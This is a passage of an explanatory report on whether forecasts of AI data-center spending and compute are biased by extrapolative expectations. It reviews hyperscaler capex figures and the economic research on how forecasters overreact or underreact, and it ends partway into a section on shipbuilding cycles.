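# Extrapolative expectations in AI infrastructure investment and compute forecasts

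## What the forecasts cover and who relies on them

Extrapolative expectations are beliefs about the future that give recent changes more weight than the process behind them justifies. For example, a person may see a few years of fast growth and project it too far ahead. Economists have measured these expectations in investors, financial analysts and company managers, and have linked them to cycles in which whole industries build more than they can use. Investment in artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether this is happening again. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers (buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to run them), and they justify the spending with forecasts of demand for computing.

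Researchers who estimate when AI will reach a given ability also use these forecasts, as do officials who write rules for AI models above a certain size, because both need to know roughly how much computing power there will be. A forecaster who extended the recent trend too far could mislead all of them. So far, though, forecasters have mostly made the opposite error. From 2024 to mid-2026 they expected far too little AI spending, and several cut their long-range figures sharply only in November 2026.

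### Who pays, and what the money buys

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, a few very large cloud companies that own data centers around the world and rent out computing by the hour. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) uses the term for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together have 65% of the world cloud market. It calls Meta a "quasi-hyperscaler" because Meta's data centers mainly serve its own apps. Other writers count Meta in full and add Oracle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that these five companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

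Neoclouds are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Many of the customers are AI labs, which train the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mostly on other companies' data centers, so a forecast of hyperscaler spending depends partly on how much rent a few labs will be able to pay.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, such as data centers, as opposed to wages or electricity. A company pays for a server up front, but accountants spread the cost over the server's expected life, so the purchase reduces its profits for several years. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) reported combined capex of over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the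 full year. US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Totals from different sources rarely match, usually because they count different things. *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a July estimate for 2026 of about $800 billion, which it attributes to the data company FactSet. That estimate is so high because it includes customers' prepayments and finance leases (long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases). A forecast that includes four Chinese companies is higher still. None of these totals covers AI alone. Amazon's planned $220 billion also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and the hyperscalers do not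 report AI revenue separately from other cloud revenue.

Computers make up about two-thirds of the cost of a data center. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack, a cabinet holding 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, costs about $4.5 million including land, building, wiring and liquid cooling, with the rack itself accounting for roughly two-thirds of that. Epoch AI estimates that the largest sites cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for hardware. Alphabet reported a similar split in its technical investment for the third quarter, with 65% going to servers and networking and 35% to data centers. It expects the servers to last about six years and the data centers seven to forty. A company that overbuilt could therefore still use its empty buildings in the next decade, but not the chips it bought this year.

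The most expensive parts of the rack are the accelerators, chips designed to do the large batches of simple arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common, but Google has its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, sold for about $34,000 at launch, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

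### From past growth to policy

A growth rate shapes beliefs about future growth, which inform spending forecasts. These forecasts lead to chip orders and then to working computing power, which in turn influences legal thresholds and timelines for AI progress.

Sales at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud unit, grew 39.3% year over year in the third quarter of 2026, after 37% the quarter before. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors to expect growth of about 40% in each of the next two years, and "meaningfully more" capex in 2027 than in 2026. His growth forecast is very close to the current rate, but that does not by itself make it extrapolative in the economists' sense. Jassy knows what customers have signed up for, which outsiders do not, and Amazon decides how much capacity it will have to sell.

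Companies act on these beliefs by ordering years before they use what they buy. At the end of September, Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its planned capex for 2026, and a further $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Those commitments cover energy and inventory as well as computing equipment. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all the world's AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Chip output can grow no faster than the slowest of these suppliers, so every buyer has a reason to commit early.

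Once chips arrive, researchers count them in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than dollars, because the price of a given amount of computing keeps falling. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. The database also aims to count chips once suppliers have delivered them, so its totals may include chips still waiting for a building and a power supply.

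Timelines and thresholds depend on a narrower quantity, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the leading language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. People who forecast AI abilities often project it forward because more compute has tended to produce more capable models. Several governments also place extra legal duties on developers whose models pass a set amount of training compute, called the compute threshold. The world's stock of chips is only a loose guide to training compute, because the top labs do not use much of that stock and their share can change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world total tripled. Still, an inflated spending forecast, if nobody corrected it along the way, would make powerful AI look nearer than it is and lead officials to expect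 too many models above the threshold.

### Who makes the forecasts

The companies publish guidance, a figure or range for the capex they plan this year, and update it as the year goes on. Guidance is half forecast and half plan, because a company decides what to spend but does not control everything that affects the total. In October, for example, Microsoft cut its 2026 figure from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Investors use guidance to value shares, and makers of chips and power equipment use it to judge how much to produce. In January the four companies' guidance added up to more than $640 billion, and by July it had risen to between $720 billion and $745 billion. Each of these is a separate forecast vintage, a forecast as it stood on a given date. Anyone who wants to know how good the January forecast was has to keep the January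 figure after the companies update it.

Analysts at banks forecast the same spending for clients who buy and sell shares. In July 2026, UBS analysts expected growth in hyperscaler capex to slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028 (Read, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Investors measure each set of results against the consensus forecast, which is the average of the published analyst forecasts. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October after its revenue and earnings came in below what analysts had expected (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, consensus capex is $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from then until 2030. So the average analyst expects one more year of roughly 40%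 growth and then almost none, rather than extrapolating the trend.

Market research firms sell forecasts to the industry, including makers of servers and memory, which have to decide how much to produce. TrendForce forecasts the combined capital spending of nine companies, five American and four Chinese. It recently raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, which would bring their combined spending above $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. But in November SemiAnalysis, which specializes in chips, lowered its forecast of accelerator spending in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at the leading labs, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centers.

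For 2027 alone, growth forecasts have ranged from 25% to 60%. Differences in when the forecasts were made and which companies they cover explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

AI research groups such as Epoch AI use the numbers for a different purpose. Epoch says its chip database is meant to help people understand what compute means for AI progress and society, rather than to support financial analysis. Its estimates are mostly in H100 equivalents (H100e), and the upper bound of most of its 90% confidence intervals is about twice the lower bound. People who write AI timelines or work on compute thresholds need estimates like these because a dollar total is of little use to them until it is converted into operations.

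### When a trend line is a bias

To call any of these forecasts biased, one needs a standard for an unbiased one. Economists use rational expectations, an idea that John Muth put forward in 1961. A forecaster has rational expectations if the forecast equals the best estimate that the information available at the time allows:

$$F_t[x_{t+1}] = E[x_{t+1} \mid I_t]$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ might be next year's capex, $F_t$ is a person's forecast of it today, $I_t$ is everything that person could know today, and $E$ is the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes. Forecasters can be wrong and still meet this standard, as long as their errors average out to zero over many forecasts and nobody could have predicted those errors from what was knowable at the time. A run of misses in one direction is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it looks, especially when a single surprise, such as the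 strength of demand for AI, caused all of them.

Extrapolation is one departure from this standard. Salesmanship is another, and it can produce the same forecast. Suppose that capex has just grown by 80%, that its normal growth is 20%, and that half of any excess over the normal rate carries into the following year. The best forecast is then 50%. A forecaster who predicts 70% has the right data but gives too much weight to the most recent growth, while one who predicts 30% gives it too little.

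But if all of the excess carried over, 80% would be the rational forecast, and the forecaster would be continuing the line. A straight trend line on a logarithmic chart assumes that growth will continue at a constant rate, which is a bias only if the forecaster should have known that growth would slow. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* drew such a line. The combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had grown about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and one more year at that rate would bring it to $770 billion in 2026. Companies and analysts had reasons to doubt the line and expected slower growth, but by October the guidance of four of the five, excluding Oracle, had reached $720 billion to $740 billion. Company definitions of capex differ, so the comparison is rough, but the trend line was more accurate than those expectations.

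Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate for two years would have ended up nearly six times too high. Whether that would have been bias or bad luck is debatable. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and depended largely on one new chip, the H100, so a careful forecaster might have recognized that it would not repeat every year. It is much harder to argue that anyone could have known the new rate would be 2.5-fold rather than 1.5-fold or fourfold.

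Long-range extrapolations are easier to doubt without hindsight. If capex started at $770 billion in 2026 and grew by 70% a year, it would reach about $6.4 trillion in 2030, roughly a fifth of current annual US output. A nearer limit is the cash that the companies' own businesses bring in. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capex would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, further growth would depend on savings, lenders and shareholders. Yet a forecaster can be certain that growth must slow without knowing when, and in this boom the people who named an early date have mostly been wrong.

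Juniewicz and You see some signs that compute growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may just be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers in volume.

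## How extrapolative beliefs work and how they are measured

Whether a slowdown is a lull or the end of a boom depends on how long fast growth usually lasts, which economists call its persistence. Economists have proposed several rules that would produce extrapolative forecasts and used surveys and laboratory experiments to test whether people follow them.

### Three rules for turning past growth into a forecast

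The earlier example, in which half of any growth above the normal rate carried over into the next year, is one case of a general formula:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu + \rho\,(g_t - \mu) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $g_t$ is growth in year $t$, $\mu$ is the normal rate, $\varepsilon$ is a surprise that nobody can foresee, and $\rho$ is persistence, a number between 0 and 1. At 0, last year's growth is no help in forecasting next year's. At 1, a burst of growth never fades. The best forecast of growth $k$ years ahead is

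$$E_t[g_{t+k}] = \mu + \rho^k (g_t - \mu)$$

Suppose normal growth is 10%, persistence is 0.5, and spending grew by 10%, 30% and then 70% over the past three years. Last year's growth was 60 points above normal. Half of that excess carries into next year, a quarter into the year after and an eighth into the third, so the best forecasts are 40%, 25% and 17.5%. Three years from now, spending should be about 2.1 times today's level.

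One way to go wrong is to average recent growth rates, with the most weight on the latest, and to use the average as the forecast:

$$F_t = a + b\sum_{j=0}^{n} w_j\, g_{t-j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{\lambda^j}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\lambda^i}$$

A lower $\lambda$ makes old observations fade faster, so the latest year counts for more. The constants $a$ and $b$ turn the weighted average into a forecast. With $\lambda = 0.5$, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the weights on the past three years are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and forecast growth is 50%. A forecaster who applied that rate to each of the next three years would expect spending to reach 3.4 times today's level. The rule includes nothing about how the industry works, so a temporary spike and a lasting change lead to the same forecast.

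A forecaster can also understand that growth will return to normal and still be wrong about how fast. Replace the true persistence $\rho$ with a believed persistence $\hat\rho$ that is too high:

$$F_t[g_{t+k}] = \mu + \hat\rho^{\,k} (g_t - \mu), \qquad \hat\rho > \rho$$

If the forecaster believes that persistence is 0.9, the growth forecasts are 64%, 59% and 54%, and the forecaster expects spending to reach about 4 times today's level after three years. The expected level is 17% too high after one year, 49% too high after two and 94% too high after three.

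Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, proposed a rule based on the representativeness heuristic, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Good news makes very good outcomes more likely than they were before, and people then give those outcomes too much weight, even if they are still unlikely. A forecaster with diagnostic expectations starts from the best forecast and adds a multiple $\theta$ of the latest news:

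$$F_t[g_{t+k}] = E_t[g_{t+k}] + \theta\,\big(E_t[g_{t+k}] - E_{t-1}[g_{t+k}]\big)$$

The term in brackets is the news, or the change in the best forecast since last year. In the example, the best forecast of next year's growth rose from 15% a year ago to 40% now, so the news is 25 percentage points. A forecaster with $\theta = 0.5$ adds half of that to 40% and expects 52.5%.

| Forecasting rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Spending after three years (today = 1) |
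|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecast, persistence 0.5 | 40% | 25% | 17.5% | 2.1 |
| Diagnostic, θ = 0.5 | 52.5% | 31% | 21% | 2.4 |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.4 |
| Believed persistence of 0.9 | 64% | 59% | 54% | 4.0 |
| Last year's growth continues | 70% | 70% | 70% | 4.9 |

A diagnostic forecaster is too optimistic only while growth beats expectations. If everyone had foreseen last year's 70% growth, there would be no news to exaggerate, and the diagnostic forecast would equal the best one. A forecaster who overstates persistence would still expect spending to reach 4 times its current level, because that forecast depends on how fast spending grew, whether or not anyone expected it. Overstated persistence is therefore more worrying in a boom that has gone on for years and no longer surprises people.

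All these rules make forecasts too gloomy during a slump. Forecasters can also understate persistence. Someone who put it at 0.2 in the example would expect spending to reach only 1.5 times today's level. Most forecasts of AI spending were also too low until mid-2026.

### What investors and finance chiefs expect

Greenwood and Shleifer (2014), in *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, fitted the weighted-average rule to people's forecasts of the stock market. They used six American surveys, the longest of which ran from 1963 to 2011. The respondents included individual investors polled by Gallup, consumers, and the finance chiefs of large companies, and one series classified investment newsletters as bullish or bearish. The samples included more than 700 investors in each of the early Gallup polls, more than 200 finance chiefs a quarter and more than 120 newsletters (Greenwood and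 Shleifer 2012, an early draft of the paper).

People expected higher returns after the market had risen. In the Gallup data, a 20% rise in share prices over the past year was associated with an expected return about 1.8 points higher for the coming year, even after allowing for how expensive shares were. The estimates of $\lambda$ from quarterly returns averaged 0.56 across the surveys, so a return from a year earlier counted only about a tenth as much as the latest quarter's. But the estimates ranged from 0.33 to 0.92, and at 0.92 a year-old return still counts about 70% as much. The past year's return alone explained 61% of the variation in the Gallup series, 13% in the finance chiefs' series, and almost none in the survey run by the economist Robert Shiller.

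Expecting high returns after a rise is reasonable if high returns then follow. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) reprints Greenwood and Shleifer's test of this. If expectations were rational, actual returns would rise on average by one point for every point that expected returns rose. But in all six surveys, returns over the next year were lower when expectations were higher. The estimates rule out the one-for-one relationship in four of the six. The evidence that optimism predicts lower returns, rather than no change in returns, is much weaker. The slope was significantly negative only for the newsletters and for the Michigan consumer survey, which had just 22 observations.

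Gennaioli and colleagues then turned from share prices to corporate investment, which is closer to the data center question. Each quarter since 1998, researchers at Duke University have asked finance chiefs how much they expect their company's earnings and capital spending to change over the next 12 months. Gennaioli and colleagues compared the answers for US nonfinancial companies with the companies' actual earnings and capital spending.

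Finance chiefs who expected higher earnings planned to invest more. Over 56 quarters, when average expected earnings growth was one percentage point higher, planned investment growth was about 0.6 points higher. Within individual companies, in a smaller sample from 2005 to 2012, the figure was about 0.4 points. Companies mostly carried out their plans. Planned and actual investment growth had a correlation of 0.78, and a one-point rise in expected earnings growth predicted about 0.6 points more actual investment growth, both in the economy as a whole and company by company. When Gennaioli and colleagues controlled for past stock returns, the economy-wide figure for actual investment fell from 0.59 to 0.28.

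Part of this link could run from investment plans to expected earnings, since a company that plans to build more may expect to earn more. Gennaioli and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much of the link. A year's investment adds only a little to a company's existing capital and usually takes longer than a year to produce sales, so it could hardly raise earnings by as much as the finance chiefs expected.

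The same finance chiefs were too optimistic after good years and too pessimistic after bad ones. Across the economy, when companies' earnings over the past year were one percentage point higher as a share of assets, the next year's earnings growth fell short of the finance chiefs' forecasts by about 9 points more. Within individual companies, the figure was about 5 points. Everyone who answered already knew past profits, so a rational forecaster would have allowed for them. The economy-wide result comes from only 57 quarters of overlapping one-year forecasts, or about 14 separate years, which included two recessions. The company data are more convincing because they cover 142 firms, and the pattern survived, though it was weaker, when Gennaioli and colleagues removed effects common to all firms in each quarter.

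### Reading the error from the revision

A researcher who tries enough variables will eventually find one that predicts forecast errors by chance. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, avoided some of this danger by using a variable that the theory picks out, the forecasters' own latest revision. They estimated

$$x_{t+h} - F_t[x_{t+h}] = \beta_0 + \beta_1\big(F_t[x_{t+h}] - F_{t-1}[x_{t+h}]\big) + \epsilon_{t,t+h}$$

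The left side is the forecast error, the outcome minus the forecast. The right side is the revision, the change in the forecast for the same date since the previous period. Suppose that analysts raise their forecast of next year's growth from 30% to 50%. If growth after revisions like this one averages 40%, the error is −10 points on a revision of +20, and $\beta_1$ is −0.5. The analysts raised their forecast too far, which is overreaction. If growth averages 60%, $\beta_1$ is +0.5, and they did not raise it far enough, which is underreaction. A slope of zero means only that the size of a revision did not help predict the error, so the forecasts could still have been inaccurate.

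A positive slope in the average forecast does not require anyone to be irrational. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in the working-paper version, consider a world in which a share $s$ of forecasters repeat their old forecast each quarter because keeping up with the news is costly, while the rest make the best possible one. The average forecast is then a mixture of old and new:

$$F_t = (1-s)\,E_t + s\,F_{t-1}$$

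Rearranging this shows how far the average lags behind the best forecast:

$$E_t - F_t = \frac{s}{1-s}\,\big(F_t - F_{t-1}\big)$$

The actual outcome differs from $E_t$ only by an unforeseeable error, so the slope of the regression is $s/(1-s)$. For forecasts of US inflation about a year ahead, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a slope of 1.2. This implies that about 55% of forecasters did not update in a given quarter, and that forecasters updated only every six or seven months on average. Across 13 economic variables, the slopes averaged close to 0.7, and eight were significantly above zero.

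Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the same regression on individual forecasters. If people had incomplete information but used it well, their own revisions would not predict their own errors, and the individual slope would be zero. The data came from two American panels of about 40 forecasters each: the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members are anonymous, and the Blue Chip survey, which names the participating financial institutions. Together the panels provided 22 series of forecasts, some starting in 1968 and all ending in 2016.

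The consensus slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and nine of those positive slopes were statistically significant at the 5% level. The individual slope was negative in 14 series, and eight of those negative slopes were significant at the same level.

| Variable forecast (Survey of Professional Forecasters) | Consensus slope | Individual slope |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
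| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Business investment | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

Business investment, the series closest to AI capex, is one of the exceptions to individual overreaction. Individual forecasters showed no measurable overreaction or underreaction, but the consensus underreacted strongly. When the consensus forecast rose by one point, actual investment growth came in about one point above the new forecast. Correcting an investment forecast based on this record would mean moving it further in the direction of the latest revision. However, the record covers total US business investment from 1981 to 2016, which never grew nearly as fast as data center spending.

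Interest rate forecasters made a more persistent mistake. For decades, their consensus was too high by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points on average for most rates, because they adjusted only partly to the long-run decline in rates.

Random noise in recorded forecasts could produce a negative individual slope without any overreaction. If a forecaster enters 5.5% instead of 5.0%, the recorded revision rises by half a point and the error falls by the same amount. To check, Bordalo and colleagues used revisions for one date to predict errors for a different date, which removes the mechanical link. The slopes were still strongly negative.

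### How a consensus underreacts when its members overreact

Suppose demand for a product is about to grow 10 percentage points faster than everyone had thought, and many forecasters each get a private hint of it, for example from a conversation with a supplier. Some hints are too strong and others too weak, but they average 10 points. Since any single hint is unreliable, the best response is to move the forecast by, say, 40% of it. Overreacting forecasters with $\theta = 0.5$ move by 60%. One who gets a hint of 20 points raises the forecast by 12 points, when the best response would be 8.

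Yet the consensus rises by only 6 points, 4 short of the truth. Averaging the hints would cancel out the noise and justify the full 10 points, but no single forecaster sees all of them. In this example the consensus would overshoot only if $\theta$ were above 1.5. In general, Bordalo and colleagues show that the consensus underreacts as long as

$$\theta < \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\Sigma}$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise in each private hint and $\Sigma$ is the variance of a forecaster's uncertainty before the hint arrives. Their own estimates put $\theta$ at about 0.5 on average, which means that forecasters respond to news about 50% more than they should.

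The more information forecasters share, the weaker this effect becomes. Noise in shared information doesn't average out, so the consensus can overreact just as its members do. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the consensus forecasts of long-term interest rates they studied showed little underreaction because everyone can see market prices. Analysts who follow the hyperscalers also get much of their news at the same time, from company guidance and earnings calls, so their consensus may not underreact the way economic consensus forecasts do.

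Even consensus forecasts overreact when analysts predict long-term earnings growth, three to five years ahead. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019) builds on an older finding that the shares analysts are most optimistic about later earn less than those they are most pessimistic about. It finds that analysts learn from actual earnings growth but exaggerate what it implies. When the consensus for a company rises, disappointing growth and lower share returns tend to follow. The paper also finds that the data fit best if analysts react to the past three years of news together, so a strong run of results can keep raising expectations for some time.

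Economists have also explained the mixture of individual overreaction and consensus underreaction without diagnostic expectations. *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise* (Sung, 2021) attributes it to unsystematic mental errors in processing new information and remembering old information. Other economists attribute it to overconfidence, meaning that forecasters trust their private information too much. Bordalo and colleagues (2020) reply that overconfidence fits less well with cases in which forecasters overreact to public information or the consensus itself overreacts.

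Researchers also disagree about whether individuals overreact at all. In a Boston Fed paper, Fuhrer found that individuals significantly underreact to new information. He used the Michigan survey of consumers and two surveys of professional forecasters, one of which was the American panel that Bordalo and colleagues used. Fuhrer's evidence relies partly on people moving back toward the previous consensus. When Bordalo and colleagues allowed for that movement, their forecasters still overreacted to their own information, often by more than before. This answers part of Fuhrer's objection, but it also shows that the result depends on which information the researcher counts as news.

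### Forecasting randomness in the laboratory

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues explain in *Overreaction and Working Memory*, a set of lecture slides, that surveys cannot settle the matter because researchers rarely know the true process behind inflation or profits and cannot see everything a forecaster knew. They therefore ran an experiment in which they knew both. They generated series of numbers from simple, stable random processes of the kind described at the start of this section, with different degrees of persistence, and asked participants to forecast the next values.

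Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, report that participants gave too much weight to the most recent observation. The bias was larger for less persistent series and for forecasts further ahead.

People overreact less to recent values when a series is more persistent, which makes sense if they overestimate persistence. Expecting the latest value to last is nearly right when a series is very persistent, but it produces a large error when that value is mostly noise. By this account, the 2023 surge in AI chip sales calls for caution because it depended largely on one new product. Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in professional forecasts of economic series.

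Diagnostic expectations in their simplest form do not explain this well. In the model of Bordalo and colleagues, the slope of the revision regression for an individual forecaster is

$$\beta = -\frac{\theta(1+\theta)}{(1+\theta)^2 + \theta^2\rho^2}$$

With $\theta$ at 0.5, this gives nearly the same value whether persistence is close to 0 (about −0.33) or close to 1 (about −0.30). The simple rule also does not account for the effect of the forecast horizon, because a single $\theta$ exaggerates news by the same proportion in forecasts for next year and for five years ahead. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in a draft of their paper, concluded that commonly used models of expectations do not easily account for the results. They proposed a model in which looking back over past information takes effort, so the latest observation has too much influence.

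In an earlier experiment by three of the same economists, participants overreacted by extrapolating but were also slow to move away from their previous forecasts (Landier, Ma and Thesmar, 2018, *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*). Extrapolation was the stronger effect. Participants showed little sign of learning, and changes in the experimental setup made little difference.

In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025) designed another experiment to compare overconfidence, misjudged persistence and diagnostic expectations directly. Participants repeatedly forecast the current and next value of a variable and earned more for accuracy. The comparison matters outside the laboratory because each explanation implies a different correction. Someone who misjudges persistence needs a better estimate of how long past booms lasted, while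 a diagnostic forecaster mainly needs to wait before acting on a surprise.

Evidence from professional forecasters also suggests greater overreaction at long horizons, though less clearly. Analysts overreact when they forecast earnings growth several years ahead, but other researchers cited by Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found that individual analysts underreact when they forecast earnings one year ahead. This seems to conflict with Gennaioli and colleagues' finding that analysts are too optimistic about next year's earnings after a profitable year. The two findings can both be true because the underreaction is to the latest change in a forecast, while the excess optimism follows a high level of profits. Because reactions differ by horizon, a record of underestimating next year's AI capex is only weak evidence that the same forecasters are underestimating capex in 2030.

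### Whether people act on their answers

Many financial economists distrust surveys. Greenwood and Shleifer quote one, Owen Lamont, who ranked survey data about beliefs "just one rung up in the quality ladder above anecdotes." People may answer carelessly or mean something other than what they appear to say.

Careless answers would not line up across surveys, but the six surveys that Greenwood and Shleifer studied had an average correlation of 43%, although they questioned different people in different words. It is harder to rule out that respondents mean something other than the return they expect. The economist John Cochrane has suggested that investors who report high expected returns may be adjusting for risk without saying so, by giving more weight to the outcomes in which they would most need the money. Greenwood and Shleifer reply that such investors would report the interest rate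 on a safe asset, but the survey answers move with the stock market.

In 14 monthly polls in the late 1990s, Gallup also asked investors for the lowest return they would accept. Their answers averaged 1.74 percentage points below the returns they expected. This is some evidence that people did not confuse the returns they expected with the returns they required, though the sample is small.

Behavior is better evidence, and more money flowed into stock funds when survey respondents were more optimistic. The correlation was positive for every survey, ranging from 0.20 for the newsletters to 0.71 for the finance chiefs. Greenwood and Shleifer also estimated the weighted-average rule on the flows and got a $\lambda$ of 0.65, not far from the surveys' average of 0.56. Flows and answers could still be correlated if both followed the market for separate reasons. The finance chiefs' survey provides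 stronger evidence because respondents also help decide their companies' budgets, and their earnings forecasts predicted actual capital spending even after Gennaioli and colleagues controlled for stock returns and several other influences.

Professional forecasters may also have reasons to publish a number other than their best guess. Bordalo and colleagues (2020) considered the likely ones. Forecasters who dislike changing their minds in public or want to stay near the consensus would revise too little, but the individual forecasts were revised too much. A desire to win attention with bold calls could explain that, but the anonymous panel also overreacted, and its members gain no publicity from being bold. Incentives could still matter more in AI, where many forecasters sell their work to companies or investors, or announce spending they control.

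### Which forecasters economists have tested

These studies cover American investors and consumers, investment newsletter writers, finance chiefs, stock analysts, professional forecasters of the US economy, and experimental participants. Some people who make AI forecasts belong to the same professions. The analysts who publish capex estimates for Amazon and Microsoft do much the same job as those who overreacted in their earnings forecasts. The finance chiefs in the Duke survey work for large US companies, but the researchers tested their earnings forecasts, not whether their capital budgets turned out to be sensible.

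None of the studies tested market research firms, AI research groups, people who write AI timelines, or officials who set compute thresholds. Their forecasts differ from those in the surveys in ways that could matter. Many are for chips or computing power rather than money, and some come with wide ranges that a regression on a single number would ignore. Researchers at groups such as Epoch AI also estimate growth rates and their uncertainty explicitly, which may keep them from giving too much weight to the latest quarter, but they could still overestimate how persistent growth is when they extend a trend line.

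AI capital spending is growing at rates far outside the range that economists have studied. In the company sample that Gennaioli and colleagues used, finance chiefs planned to raise capital spending by an average of 5% over the next year, while the largest AI spenders have been raising theirs by 70% a year. Values of $\theta$ or $\lambda$ measured in ordinary times may not apply to such a boom.

The revision regression also needs a lot of data. Each observation requires two forecasts for the same date, made at different times, and the actual outcome. Professional economic forecasters have supplied such forecasts every quarter for decades, but AI capex has been forecast separately for only a few years. Companies also revise their estimates in response to much of the same news, so their revisions are not fully independent. Forecasts for 2030 cannot be used yet because the outcome is unknown,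 and the experiments suggest that overreaction is strongest at such long horizons.

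## How optimistic forecasts become excess capacity

Other industries have already built capacity based on forecasts that proved too high. In each case the capacity took years to build, so companies that overestimated demand for ships, cables or power stations found out only after they had spent the money.

### Why delay turns an error into a cycle

Suppose that demand for some kind of equipment jumps, and that new equipment takes three years to arrive. Until then, existing owners can charge more, and their profits attract orders from both owners and newcomers. Prices stay high for those three years because none of the new equipment is in use yet, so each month's results seem to confirm the optimistic forecasts, and orders continue. Deliveries then begin and continue until three years after the last optimistic order. Prices fall and orders stop. The surplus lasts until demand catches up or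 the equipment wears out, and by then so few companies are ordering that the next shortage is already developing.

A company can feed this cycle by projecting a jump in demand too far ahead, as it would under the belief rules described earlier. It can also forecast demand perfectly but fail to allow for the capacity that rivals will build in response, an error economists call competition neglect. Joe Roth, a former chairman of Walt Disney Studios, explained why so many big films open on the same weekend: "you don't think that everybody else is thinking the same way." L'Huillier, Lopez and Singh (2025), in *A Behavioral Foundation for the Investment Wedge*, trace the idea to Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, who found that overconfident people enter markets too often. They also cite Kahneman, who thought such errors were especially common where feedback is slow.

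A simplified calculation, in which all builders order at once, gives a sense of scale. Let $D$ be the shortage and $X$ the total that the industry builds. Builders foresee only a share $1-c$ of that total, and they keep ordering until they expect the shortage to be gone:

$$(1-c)\,X = D \quad\Rightarrow\quad X = \frac{D}{1-c}$$

With a shortage of 100 units and $c = 0.3$, they build about 143. If they also overestimate the shortage by half, they build 150/0.7, or about 214. Overestimating the shortage would alone produce a surplus of 50 units, and overlooking other construction would alone produce 43. Together the two errors produce a surplus of 114, because builders overlook 30% of a larger amount of construction.

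The errors can also offset each other. Builders who underestimate a shortage by 30% and overlook 30% of the industry's expansion will together build exactly enough to fill the shortage. Forecasts of AI demand that were too low therefore don't prove that companies have accounted for one another's data centers.

### What happened to shipowners

The best evidence on both errors comes from dry bulk ships, which carry loose cargo such as coal, iron ore and grain. These ships have many owners, are much alike and trade in a busy secondhand market, so researchers can work out what an owner earned by buying a ship, renting it out and selling it later. Greenwood and Hanson did this with monthly data in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015).

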